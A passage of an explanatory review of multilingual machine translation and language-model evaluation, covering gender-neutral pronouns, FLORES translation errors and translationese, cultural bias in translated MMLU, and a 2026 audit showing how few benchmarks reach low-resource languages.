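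The 2026 WMT list has the same gap. Five of its target languages, Armenian, Estonian, Indonesian, Kazakh and Northern Sámi, use one pronoun for both "he" and "she", as Finnish does. The correct Estonian translation of "she" is *ta*, which doesn't show whether the system identified the gender. In the other direction, the system would have to choose how to translate *ta*. WMT tests all five languages only as targets, so a system could win the Estonian competition and still translate *ta* as "he" whenever it refers to a doctor.

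### GATE X-E tests the neglected direction

The most detailed material on this problem comes from Microsoft's *GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024). It contains sentences in Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, which have no gendered personal pronouns, with their English translations. An earlier version of the test set, GATE, tested translation in the usual direction, from English into French, Spanish and Italian.

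The team drew sentence pairs from public collections, including European Parliament debates, TED talks and film subtitles. They kept pairs whose English side contained at least one word from a list of 79 gendered nouns and pronouns, such as "mother", "duke" or "his". Annotators then chose suitable sentences and marked each person whose gender appears in the English but not in the source. They wrote feminine and masculine versions of each sentence, and a neutral version where English has a natural word for it. All the annotators were native speakers of the source language with advanced degrees in linguistics or a related field. This produced between 1,250 and 1,850 items per language.

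One Turkish item shows how much a translator has to keep track of. The sentence means that somebody's father left that person the car in his will. Turkish has separate words for father and mother, so "father" and "his will" must stay masculine in all versions. The person who gets the car has no gender in Turkish, which allows three translations:

- Her father left her the car in his will.
- His father left him the car in his will.
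- Their father left them the car in his will.

As a second example, a system may translate a Turkish sentence as "He asked his sister if she would visit", although the Turkish word *kardeş* only means "sibling" and the sentence doesn't specify the asker's gender either. Each of the two people could be translated as female, male or neutral, so there are nine valid translations. Adding *kız*, "girl", before *kardeş* specifies a sister and leaves only three. The system could produce the same English sentence in both cases, so nobody could tell from the English alone whether it had made up the sibling's gender.

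Between 20% and 30% of the items are controls, in which the source states the gender of everyone whose gender is marked in the English, so a system should change nothing. Because the annotators treated first names as neutral, a sentence about Beyza, typically a woman's name, has three accepted translations, although many readers would expect "her".

Rarrick and colleagues used the set to test a fix in which they gave GPT-4 a source sentence and an English translation, and asked for all-feminine, all-masculine and all-neutral versions that kept any stated gender unchanged. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the annotators' version exactly, whereas one wrong pronoun in a long sentence would barely change a BLEU score.

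When gender appeared only in English pronouns and the original translation used a single gender, GPT-4 got between 96% and 99% of the versions right. When gendered nouns were involved, accuracy was mostly between 50% and 80%, and it fell to 34% for one group of Finnish sentences. Some of those failures were acceptable translations worded differently from the annotators' choice. In the pronoun sentences, GPT-4 was usually a few points more accurate on masculine versions than on feminine ones. OpenAI has since replaced the model several times, so the exact figures are out of date, but nouns make the task harder for any system because it has to work out which person each word refers to and check that person against the source.

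GATE X-E can't show how often translation systems invent a gender in everyday use, because it contains only sentences with gendered English translations, and the study measured how well GPT-4 repaired existing translations. Some of the source sentences are probably translations themselves, since many TED talks and film subtitles start out in English. Every language pair in the set includes English, so it can't test translation from Finnish into Spanish.

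WMT now offers a way to test translation into English, the neglected direction. Since 2018 it has accepted test suites, which outside researchers build to probe particular weaknesses. In 2025 six of these suites showed that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard text, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, gender. WMT (2026) began to accept suites in directions that the general task doesn't cover. Yusuf Öztop used the 2026 round to test Turkish into English for occupational stereotypes and for a tendency to default to men.

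### Metrics may not work equally well in both directions

Testing translation in both directions doesn't guarantee that the two scores mean the same thing. Isaac Thompson makes this claim in the title of his WMT 2026 paper, *AmanaMT: Translation Direction Predicts Automatic Metric Reliability*. Older WMT results show how much reliability can vary even when the source text stays the same.

In 2024 the organisers checked their human reference translations with the GEMBA-MQM metric, which uses GPT-4 to find errors. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts a point. The professional translations of the same English texts averaged −1.38 in Spanish and −3.33 in Hindi. The company that supplied the Hindi called it flawless, but human raters agreed with the metric and placed it in only the third-best group of translations. They also placed the Ukrainian reference in the third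 group, but the metric did not detect the problem. It gave the Ukrainian −1.78, a better score than the Czech reference, which the raters put in the top group.

WMT's choice of directions also affects future metrics, because developers train them on WMT's human ratings. The general task has not added ratings of translations into English since 2023, so metrics for that direction have to be trained on the output of older systems, which made different mistakes. Pairs without English have other problems. The 2026 metrics competition had no reference translations for Czech into Ukrainian, so its organisers decided to analyse that pair separately because they expected that some metrics would not work without a reference.

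## What happens when every test begins as an English text?

WMT's general task covers only 23 translation directions. Researchers who want to test another, such as Twi (a language of Ghana) into Japanese, often turn to FLORES, a family of parallel test sets that Facebook (now Meta) started. Language model developers use it too. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) surveyed the tests that developers report when they release open multilingual models. One of the three most popular tests of generated text was FLORES-200, whose sentences were all originally written in English.

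### How Facebook built FLORES

The original FLORES of 2019 covered only Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) collected 3,001 English sentences for its successor, described in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. About a third come from each of three Wikipedia sister projects: Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Staff picked a few consecutive sentences from each article, and just over half of the sentences are about travel.

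Goyal and colleagues chose English for practical reasons. Several low-resource languages have few well-written Wikipedia articles. Collecting separate text for thousands of language pairs would also have required professional translators who could read both languages of each pair, and there are too few of them.

For each language, one agency translated the sentences, then another counted the errors and gave a quality score out of 100. Translations that scored below 90 went back for another attempt, and 45 languages went back at least once. Each language took two months on average. The biggest problem was that some translators copied from online translation engines, although the guidelines forbade it. A copied reference translation favours the engine it came from, so the team rejected any batch in which more than 10% of the sentences looked copied. The team left out several languages that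 never reached 90, and about half of those in the final set scored above 95.

FLORES-200 doubled the number of languages in 2022. The current version, FLORES+, covers more than 220, and outside teams have added languages such as Erzya and Tuvan, both from Russia. It contains 2,009 of the original sentences. Researchers also build other tests from FLORES, so its faults can spread to them. For example, *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) turned 1,212 English–Greek pairs from FLORES into 1,850 items with deliberate errors.

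### What a Twi–Japanese score compares

A FLORES test from Twi into Japanese pairs two separate translations of the same English sentences. If the translations differ in meaning, a system can lose points without making a mistake.

*Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in FLORES+ translations that would keep correct translations from matching the references. In one English sentence, a politician named Hsieh says that "the photogenic Ma" is more style than substance. The Japanese reference says that Ma looks better in photographs than in real life. If the Twi version of the sentence is accurate, a system that translates it correctly into Japanese will not match the reference.

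In another sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the version in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, there are no police or protesters, and people are told to organise the houses that blocked the way. A perfect translation from Jinghpaw into Japanese would therefore be about houses, but the Japanese reference would presumably still be about a protest.

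### Native speakers check the translations

Taguchi and colleagues recruited one native speaker each of Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani (written in Arabic script). All four were fluent in English and had some translation experience. They compared the first 50 sentences of FLORES+ with the English originals, using the error categories from Facebook's guidelines, and rated each error as minor, major or critical, with critical meaning that the error makes the translation unfit for use.

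| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

Goyal and colleagues never published the formula behind their 90% standard, so Taguchi and colleagues devised one formula and adapted another. The sentence score gives 3 points for a correct sentence, 2 for a minor error, 1 for a major error and 0 for a critical error, then divides the total by the maximum. This is strict, since a text with one minor error in every sentence would score only 67%. The word score subtracts 1, 5 or 10 points per error and divides by the number of words. Asante Twi passes 90% on the word score but not on the sentence score, so it's unclear whether it meets the original standard. Jinghpaw falls far short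 on both.

The kinds of error also differ by language. In Jinghpaw, 22 sentences had mistranslations and 20 had missing information. In South Azerbaijani, 29 sentences had spelling errors, and the annotator repeatedly objected to a missing invisible character that keeps certain letters apart. Without it, readers can mistake a vowel for an *h*. A system that spells such words correctly may lose points on a metric that matches whole words.

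With only one annotator per language and 50 sentences, the estimates are imprecise, and nobody could check whether a second speaker would agree. But another team had already corrected the FLORES sets for four African languages in 2024, so the problems aren't confined to this sample.

The annotators blamed many of the difficulties on the English sentences. The Jinghpaw speaker knew of no widely accepted word for a tennis "net point", a football "goal" or a "pit stop" in motor racing, and Jinghpaw has no native word for "spring" because its region doesn't have four seasons. Neither the Jinghpaw nor the Twi annotator knew how to translate a sports "season". Both also had to split long English sentences to make them read naturally. Even the Japanese annotator did not know the term "co-driver". The same annotator noticed that the translators had used the polite style of conversation and television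 news for written articles.

Meta's later work supports the idea that English is a poor starting point. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that translation agencies relying only on English delivered worse translations, raised costs and left much of the work undone. French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish were easier to translate from. The Meta team also criticises FLORES for giving translators too little context, such as the gender of a person identified only by name. *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's replacement, for which linguists wrote the sentences in eight languages other than English.

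### High scores without good translation

Taguchi and colleagues also tested whether a system could score points by copying names. They used a language model to find the names in each English sentence, then submitted those names as the translation, followed by the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid BLEU's penalty for short output. They did this for languages written in the Latin alphabet, where names often stay the same, and got an average BLEU score of 0.29.

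They call this score non-trivial, but it is weak evidence. Their other BLEU scores run from 0 to 100, and if 0.29 is on the same scale, copying names gains almost nothing. The test may also understate the benefit to a real system, because the 50 dummy words never match the reference and so lower the score.

The Jinghpaw translation experiment is more informative. The team took NLLB, a translation system from the same Meta project as FLORES-200, and trained it further on about 38,000 sentence pairs from folktales and accounts of local culture and history, plus 3,000 dictionary examples. They then compared the further-trained system with the original on held-out stories, FLORES+ and 222 lines of dialogue from a Jinghpaw reader. The table gives BLEU scores for the larger of two NLLB models.

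| Direction | Test | Original NLLB | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw into English | Stories | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| | FLORES+ | 14.0 | 5.4 |
| | Dialogue | 16.7 | 23.5 |
| English into Jinghpaw | Stories | 4.2 | 12.3 |
| | FLORES+ | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| | Dialogue | 17.0 | 22.8 |

The further training improved translation of stories and dialogue but cut the FLORES+ scores by more than half. The gain on stories is unsurprising, since the system had trained on similar text. The gain on dialogue matters more because none of the training data was dialogue. But one of the paper's authors, the linguist Keita Kurabe, had compiled the stories, the dictionary and the dialogues, so they may share spellings and translation habits that helped the retrained system. Some of the loss on FLORES+ may also be real, if the system forgot vocabulary for news and travel. The references can't show whether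 it did, since the native speaker accepted only one of the 50.

### How translated source text changes the scores

FLORES would have a problem even if every translation were accurate, because translations tend to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit than original writing, and they keep traces of the language they came from. These traits, known as translationese, make a text easier for a system to translate, particularly if it was first written in the target language.

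WMT's organisers ran into this problem because they wanted to save money. For the 2017 test between Chinese and English, they took 1,000 sentences from Chinese news and 1,001 from English news, and paid translators to translate each set into the other language. They then used all 2,001 sentences to test both directions, so about half of the source text in each direction was a translation.

In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, based on a test set that included Chinese text translated from English. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reassessed the claim and found that human translators were still significantly better on the sentences first written in Chinese. The difference disappeared on the Chinese text translated from English. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*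 (2020) found that this translated text also had a less varied vocabulary.

The original test was small, however. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) point out in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* that Microsoft's raters saw only 92 different sentences originally written in Chinese and 89 translated into Chinese.

In *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, Zhang and Toral (2019) looked for the same effect in all the WMT news tests from 2016 to 2018. They split each test set by the documents' original language and recalculated the human ratings. In all 17 translation directions, the best systems scored higher when the source was a translation, although the difference was sometimes tiny.

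| Direction and year | Best score, original source | Best score, translated source |
|---|---|---|
| English into Turkish, 2017 | 40.0 | 65.2 |
| English into Latvian, 2017 | 43.2 | 66.1 |
| English into German, 2017 | 67.8 | 77.3 |
| Chinese into English, 2017 | 71.7 | 77.1 |
| Russian into English, 2018 | 80.9 | 81.0 |

The effect on rankings was smaller. Zhang and Toral compared the ranking on the whole test with the ranking on original sources alone, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was 0.35 for German into English in 2017 and 0.30 for English into Finnish in 2018. But most of the changes in order were between systems whose scores were too close to separate statistically. When Zhang and Toral counted such systems as tied, the coefficients rose to 0.94 and 0.97. Removing half the sentences also causes some reordering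 by itself.

Graham and colleagues found that human raters usually ranked systems similarly on both halves. Even for Turkish into English in 2018, which they single out as a more serious divergence, the correlation was 0.70. BLEU rankings were much less stable, with a correlation as low as 0.11. This is a concern for FLORES, because developers usually report automatic scores on it.

Graham and colleagues recommended dropping translated source text, and WMT began to do so in 2019. WMT's *translation task* (2019) describes separate tests for each direction between English and Chinese, Czech, German, Finnish and Russian, using only documents first written in the source language. For Gujarati, Kazakh and Lithuanian, which were new to the task, the organisers kept the old method, in which half the source text was translated. By 2025, every source text was original, according to Kocmi and colleagues.

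The change also made it more expensive to test a language pair in both directions, which may have contributed to WMT's later decision to stop testing translation into English.

### Does translationese matter in FLORES?

The effect depends on the direction of translation. From English into Twi, the source text is original, so the problem doesn't arise. From Twi into English, the source was itself translated from English, the target language, which is the arrangement that WMT abandoned. From Twi into Japanese, the source was translated from a third language, a case that neither Zhang and Toral nor Graham and colleagues tested. The Twi source may be simpler than natural Twi, but it won't contain traces of Japanese that make translation easier.

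Goyal and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2021 but guessed that it would have little effect on low-resource languages, where systems made so many severe mistakes that subtler differences would hardly matter. They also argued that being able to test neglected pairs such as Xhosa–Zulu and Spanish–Aymara was worth the risk.

Their guess conflicts with a finding by Zhang and Toral, whom they cite, that the effect was larger in directions where systems translated worse, as the Turkish and Latvian results illustrate. Those languages have far more data than Aymara, so the pattern may not hold for languages with so little. Systems have also improved greatly since 2021, which weakens the argument that the systems' mistakes mask everything else.

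Because FLORES uses the same sentences in every language, a model trained on it in one translation direction has seen the content of the test in every other direction. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) studies this kind of contamination in 15 languages using Bloomz, a language model whose developers trained it on FLORES.

### Exam questions that assume an American student

The best-known question-answering test for language models is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compiled from English sources. Developers often report results on translated versions. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined how many of the questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture.

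For Global MMLU, 200 annotators read a random sample of 2,850 questions in English, 50 per subject. At least three people judged whether answering each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A label counted if at least half of them chose it. The 792 questions (28%) with at least one such label were classed as culturally sensitive.

| Subject area | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Share |
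|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |

Of the questions that annotators tied to a single culture, 86.5% involved Western culture and 1.1% involved African cultures. Almost three-quarters of the Western questions were about the United States. Among questions tied to a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. All the sampled questions on moral scenarios were culturally sensitive, partly because the instructions specify American moral standards.

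Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 language models on the whole sample and on each part of it. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the questions that required no cultural knowledge, compared with 5.7 on the culturally sensitive questions. Some models moved by as many as five places in Malagasy.

These figures probably overstate the role of culture. The culturally neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking is bound to resemble the overall one. The culturally sensitive questions have a noisier ranking because there are fewer of them, and more than half come from the humanities. A model that is good at history and weak at mathematics would therefore rank higher on them regardless of its cultural knowledge. The mix of subjects also affects the raw scores. Models did better on the sensitive questions in the full sample, but worse on them in a smaller version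 with 200 questions of each kind.

When a model correctly answers a question written in Yoruba about US government, the answer shows that it can process Yoruba and has information about US government. If it gets the question wrong, the answer alone doesn't show which of the two it lacked. Neither result shows whether it has information about government in Nigeria, where most Yoruba speakers live.

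Translation can also change results when there is no right answer to look up, as in open-ended chat. Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and translated them into another language and back. They asked GPT-4o to choose between the answers of two language models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Aya's average lead grew by 0.02 when the prompts were translated by Google Translate and by 0.14 when they were translated by a larger Aya model, on a scale where 1 means winning every comparison. They suspect that Aya copes better with translated text because its training data included more of it. They recommend using prompts originally written in the language being tested.

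### What is comparability worth?

The main argument for translated tests is that they are cheap and give every language the same items. This helps explain why translations from English make up more than half of the benchmark material that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) acknowledge that tests created in Polish, Greek or Norwegian are better suited to those languages. But the tests differ in their tasks and methods, so a Polish score can't be compared with a Greek one. Their alternative, EU20, contains five English tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages.

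Translated tests can also reveal weaknesses. One paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* used a translated benchmark to show that the usual selection of languages makes models look better at low-resource languages than they are. It concludes that machine translation is not yet fully reliable for translating benchmarks, but that ignoring it would waste a chance to track progress in languages other than English.

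This argument is strongest for subjects such as mathematics and science, where hardly any Global MMLU questions depend on culture. An algebra problem is the same in Yoruba and English, so if the translation is sound, a lower score in Yoruba points to a real weakness in the model.

Translating the same items into several languages doesn't guarantee equally hard tests. Thellmann and colleagues found that the translated versions of ARC, a set of school science questions, drew the worked examples shown to models from both the easy and hard parts, while the English version drew them only from the same part as the question. The estimated quality of the translations also varied, with a median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of about 0.87 for German and 0.75 for Latvian. A gap between two languages may come from the translations as well as from the model.

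The same applies to FLORES. If a system scores lower for English into Jinghpaw than for English into Japanese, some of the gap may come from the Jinghpaw references, a quarter of which had critical errors in Taguchi's sample. Even when two systems are scored against the same references, faults in those references can favour one system over the other. A developer who relied on FLORES+ to choose between the two versions of NLLB would have rejected the one that translated Jinghpaw dialogue better.

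## How few evaluations reach low-resource languages, and why?

FLORES+ covers more than 220 languages, but far fewer have tests of anything beyond translation. In an October 2026 audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks that together cover 219 languages, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 types of task, while low-resource languages typically had tests for one to three.

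### What the audit counted

The team found the benchmarks through literature searches, leaderboards and community repositories. The benchmarks include well-known tests such as XNLI, in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and newer ones from African and Indian research groups. Of the 51 benchmarks, 22 mix or collect older datasets, so the same dataset can appear in several. The team therefore split the benchmarks into 242 separate datasets and counted each combination of dataset and language once, so a dataset with questions in ten languages counts as ten combinations.

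Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, extracted details from each benchmark's paper, including the languages and tasks, whether the items were translations, whether native speakers had annotated them, and whether they reflected local culture. The model attached a supporting passage and a confidence rating to its answers, and the team then checked the results against the original papers and dataset pages.

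The 51 benchmarks are not a random sample. At least 15 cover only Indian languages, which probably helps explain why Hindi is among the most tested languages, along with Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic. Each of these five appears in 19 or more datasets. Sub-Saharan Africa has the most languages in the audit (62), followed by Europe (45) and South Asia (43). The Americas have 14 and Central Asia has 9. Oceania has only 2, although more than 1,400 languages are spoken there.

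*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) compares similar counts with the number of languages in each region. The figures are approximate because Marivate selected representative studies instead of searching exhaustively.

| Region | Languages | Languages with a test | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,144 | Fewer than 80 | Any benchmark |
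| Southeast Asia | About 1,300 | 36 | The SEACrowd collection |
| South Asia | About 800 | 29 | The IndicGenBench benchmark |
| Americas | Over 1,000 | Fewer than 25 | Benchmarks for Indigenous languages |

Uppadhyay and colleagues give conflicting figures for the languages that appear in only one dataset. They report 36% in most places, but in one passage they give 48 of 219 languages and call that 37%. Since 48 of 219 is 22%, and 36% would be about 79 languages, it is unclear which figure is right. Nobody can check results for these languages against a second dataset.

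### Many languages, few tests of each

Low-resource languages don't get most of the attention, even though about 65% of the languages in the audit belong to resource classes 0 and 1, the two with the least data, and only 5% belong to class 5. There are two reasons for this.

Most languages are low-resource. Joshi and colleagues put 2,413 of their 2,485 languages (97%) in classes 0 and 1, the two with the fewest resources. A random sample of languages would therefore include far more low-resource languages than the audit does.

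The 65% figure also counts a language once, whether researchers have tested it on one dataset or forty. One broad translation set can therefore add dozens of low-resource languages to the count, even if no other dataset covers them. In the audit, the ten class 5 languages account for 360 combinations of dataset and language, an average of 36 each, while all the class 0 languages together account for 178.

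The types of test also differ between classes. In class 0, 29% of the combinations test translation and 25% test sentiment analysis or other classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, while coding, safety and following instructions account for about 1% each. In class 5, mathematics and reasoning make up 11%, document search and related tasks 9%, and safety 7%. A developer could therefore have a good translation score for a class 0 language but no evidence on whether the model can solve a problem or refuse a dangerous request in that language.

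Safety tests are rare in every language. Uppadhyay and colleagues count roughly 25 safety combinations, nearly all in better-resourced languages. This total looks too low, because safety tests make up 7% of the 360 combinations in class 5, which is already 25, and 9% of those in class 4. Even if the total were larger, class 0 would have only one or two safety combinations.

### Broad coverage usually means translation

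Of the combinations of dataset and language, 56% are translations from English, 36% consist of items written in the language itself, and 8% consist of partly adapted items. If each dataset counts once, regardless of how many languages it covers, 53% are original and 35% are translations from English. The results differ because a translated dataset usually covers more languages than an original one.

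This also explains an apparent contradiction with an earlier survey. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks were not translations. The survey counted a test in one language the same as a test in fifty and left out translation datasets such as FLORES, so its figure is closer to the audit's 53% than to the audit's 36%. Although the survey also excluded English-only benchmarks, English was still the most common language, with nearly 1,000 appearances.

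Low-resource languages depend most on translated material. Only about 20% of the class 0 combinations use original items, compared with about 40% in class 5. Sub-Saharan Africa is an exception, with the highest share of original material of any region, because research groups there wrote datasets from scratch. But the datasets that do best on originality and cultural content each cover few languages.

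Sparse testing also makes contamination harder to notice. To check for it, Uppadhyay and colleagues had another model write nine paraphrases of each item in nine datasets. A model that does clearly better on the original wording has probably memorised it. Across seven models, they flagged 68% of model-language combinations for PAWS-X, a 2019 test of recognising paraphrases, and 45% for MGSM, a 2022 set of school mathematics problems. The rates were 1.7% for Global MMLU and zero for MILU, both from late 2024.

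These results are inconclusive for low-resource languages. Earlier studies that looked for overlapping text flagged all seven models they tested on FLORES, but the paraphrase method flagged only 1.2% of combinations. The method also needs good paraphrases, which a model writes less reliably in languages with little data. As Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge, a low contamination rate in such a language may only mean that the check doesn't work well there.

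### What developers report when they release a model

Developers may not use a benchmark even when one exists. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. They gave each release one point for each of five things: disclosing the mix of training languages, reporting any multilingual dataset, listing the languages tested, naming a method for detecting contamination, and giving that method's results.

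| Information reported | Open-weight models (15) | Closed models (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of training languages | 9 | 0 |
| Languages tested | 11 | 1 |
| Contamination results | 3 | 0 |
| Average score out of 5 | 2.47 | 0.75 |

Eight of the 23 releases (35%) report no multilingual dataset. INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM were the most common multilingual tests, but each appears in only four reports. Developers almost never used AfroBench, IrokoBench or MILU, whose items were written in the languages they test. Even developers who focus on under-served languages may report few results that others can compare. Sarvam, an Indian company, trained its model on 22 Indian languages but reported results mainly on its own new benchmark, scored by an LLM judge.

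Only four releases include multilingual safety results: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other developers reported English-only safety tests or none at all. Companies may run more tests than they publish, particularly for closed models, but users and outside researchers can rely only on what developers publish.

### Who takes part in chatbot comparisons

The website Chatbot Arena also ranks language models by public vote. Visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, so the languages they write in affect which models rank higher.

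In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) sampled 600 conversations from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection and compared their languages with an estimate of the languages of internet users.

| Language | Conversations (of 600) | Share of conversations | Estimated share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 458 | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 11 | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 10 | 1.7% | 7.9% |
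| Arabic | 1 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 1 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Indonesian | 1 | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The sample matches the full collection well. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 English conversations out of one million, or 78%.

The comparison with internet users is weaker. Zahra and colleagues attribute the estimates to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but their reference list has no source from that agency. It does list the website Internet World Stats, whose March 2020 figures match theirs for English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. The estimates are also old, and they assign each person a single language.

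The conversations also represent the voters only loosely. They date from April to August 2023, and some come from a demo site for the Vicuna model, where people chatted without comparing models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that Vicuna received the most conversations because it was the site's default model.

Other collections have a smaller share of English, but it is still the most common language. In *WildChat* (2024), a set of ChatGPT conversations, 53% of turns are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. In *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbot platforms, 61.8% of conversations are in English and 18% in Japanese. The share depends on where researchers collect conversations, so the 76.3% figure describes one site in 2023 better than it describes chatbot users in general.

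### Missing text and missing people

One basic reason low-resource languages have few evaluations is that little text is available in them. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's August 2026 article *How well does AI speak your language?* Languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them.

The text available in low-resource languages often covers only a few subjects. In 2021, Haddow and colleagues found that the only English–Fon material in the largest public collection came from Jehovah's Witnesses publications. The publishers later asked for it to be withdrawn because of copyright. For many other language pairs, researchers have only religious texts or translations of software menus. A test made from these would show how well a system translates scripture or error messages, but would show little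 about how well it translates news or medical advice.

Researchers can search the web for more translations, but the search tools need resources that these languages lack. Programs that recognise a page's language often make mistakes with rare languages, and programs that match sentences with their translations usually rely on an existing translation system.

Automatically collected sentence pairs are also less accurate when real translations are rare. Suppose one in 100,000 candidate pairs is a genuine English–Fon translation, and a program finds all of these but also wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the others. It will collect about 100 false pairs for every true one. The same program could work well for English–French, where translations are far more common.

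Government policy can ease the shortage. India translates many official documents into several of its languages, and researchers have used these translations to build collections that pair Indian languages with each other, without English.

Good tests also need people who can write, translate and judge the material. Marivate says early teams sometimes had a single annotator per language, and argues that the shortage became more serious once models began to write long answers. An annotator needs to read the language to mark a review as positive or negative, but judging medical advice also requires knowing whether it is accurate, natural and suitable for local readers. For many languages, few such people are available, and automatic metrics and LLM judges are not always reliable enough to replace them.

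Researchers who can't find evaluators through their own contacts often use online work platforms. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) reports that annotators on these platforms rarely deal directly with the researchers. They do a job for a set fee, so a project may have to recruit all over again each time.

A test with few writers can also reflect their personal interests. SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions in English, has 117 questions about when particular Colombian municipalities were founded. Zahra and colleagues traced them all to one contributor. Counting questions by country would make SimpleQA seem to cover Colombia well. Such problems are hard to spot in other benchmarks because only 8 of the 51 in the 2026 audit describe their annotators' backgrounds.

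### What it would cost

Wu and colleagues estimate that the multilingual benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 cost more than $11 million. They assumed an average of ten cents per item, which may be enough for a simple label but is very little for a professional translation or a careful judgement of a long answer.

Filling the gaps would still be affordable for a large technology company, though far beyond a typical university project. The audit contains 160 languages in classes 0 to 2, and creating tests for 14 types of task in each would take 2,240 combinations of language and task. At 1,000 items per combination and $5 per item, the total would be $11.2 million, about the same as Wu and colleagues' estimate for four years of benchmarks. This calculation ignores the cost of finding and training people and covers only a small fraction of the world's languages, but it suggests that annotators' pay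 can't be the only obstacle.

Low pay can make the shortage of people worse. Marivate describes projects that ask communities for a lot of annotation without matching pay, recognition or control over the resulting models. Some communities now want to keep ownership of their language data and decide how others may use it. Negotiating such agreements takes time and trust, which slows benchmark building. Outsiders can't easily judge how fair the pay is, since only 17 of the 51 audited benchmarks disclose any details of it.

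### Why researchers return to the same languages

A researcher with a new method usually has to show that it beats earlier ones. For English–German, this can be as easy as running the new system on a standard test set and comparing the score with published results. For Hausa–Yoruba, the researcher may have to find or create test data, run the competing systems and convince reviewers that the comparison is fair. Using the same pair as earlier papers is therefore safer, and it gives later researchers another result to compare against.

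*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) attributes the field's rapid progress partly to standard benchmarks and the prestige researchers gain by improving on them. The same rewards give researchers little reason to work on languages without a benchmark. Marivate makes a similar point about 2019 to 2022, when scores on standard benchmarks became the main way to show a contribution.

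Covering more languages takes extra work, but it doesn't bring noticeably more citations. Blasi and colleagues tested this with data from the ACL Anthology, which then held more than 60,000 papers, and ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same year and event. Adding the number of languages to their statistical model did not noticeably improve its predictions of citations.

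So multilingual papers were not cited less either, but their authors did more work for the same reward. The evidence is limited because a program identified the languages by searching for their names, and a paper can mention a language without testing it. Citations also don't show how reviewers treated papers, or what happened to work that was never published.

Academic rewards can also widen coverage. Universal Dependencies, which collects grammatically analysed sentences, and UniMorph, which collects word forms, give contributors publications or co-authorship. By 2021 researchers had tested how well systems analyse sentence structure in about 90 languages and produce word forms in about 140, while the standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another covered 15. The grammatical tasks need only small, carefully prepared datasets. Translation needs much more data and computing power,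 so offering co-authorship alone would probably do less for it.

Money also affects who builds the tests. Wu and colleagues found that China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States account for at least 40% of multilingual benchmark development. China's share rose from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024. Funders are likely to favour languages that matter to their own country or market, as the sponsors of WMT do when they pay for particular language pairs. This would leave out languages that matter mainly in countries with small research budgets, and helps explain why Indian languages are relatively well represented.

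### Measuring performance against demand

Counting tests gives every missing test equal weight. Blasi and colleagues propose a measure that also accounts for how many people would benefit from a technology. It has two parts for each language, utility and demand.

Utility is the system's performance in a language divided by the best possible performance:

utility = performance ÷ best possible performance

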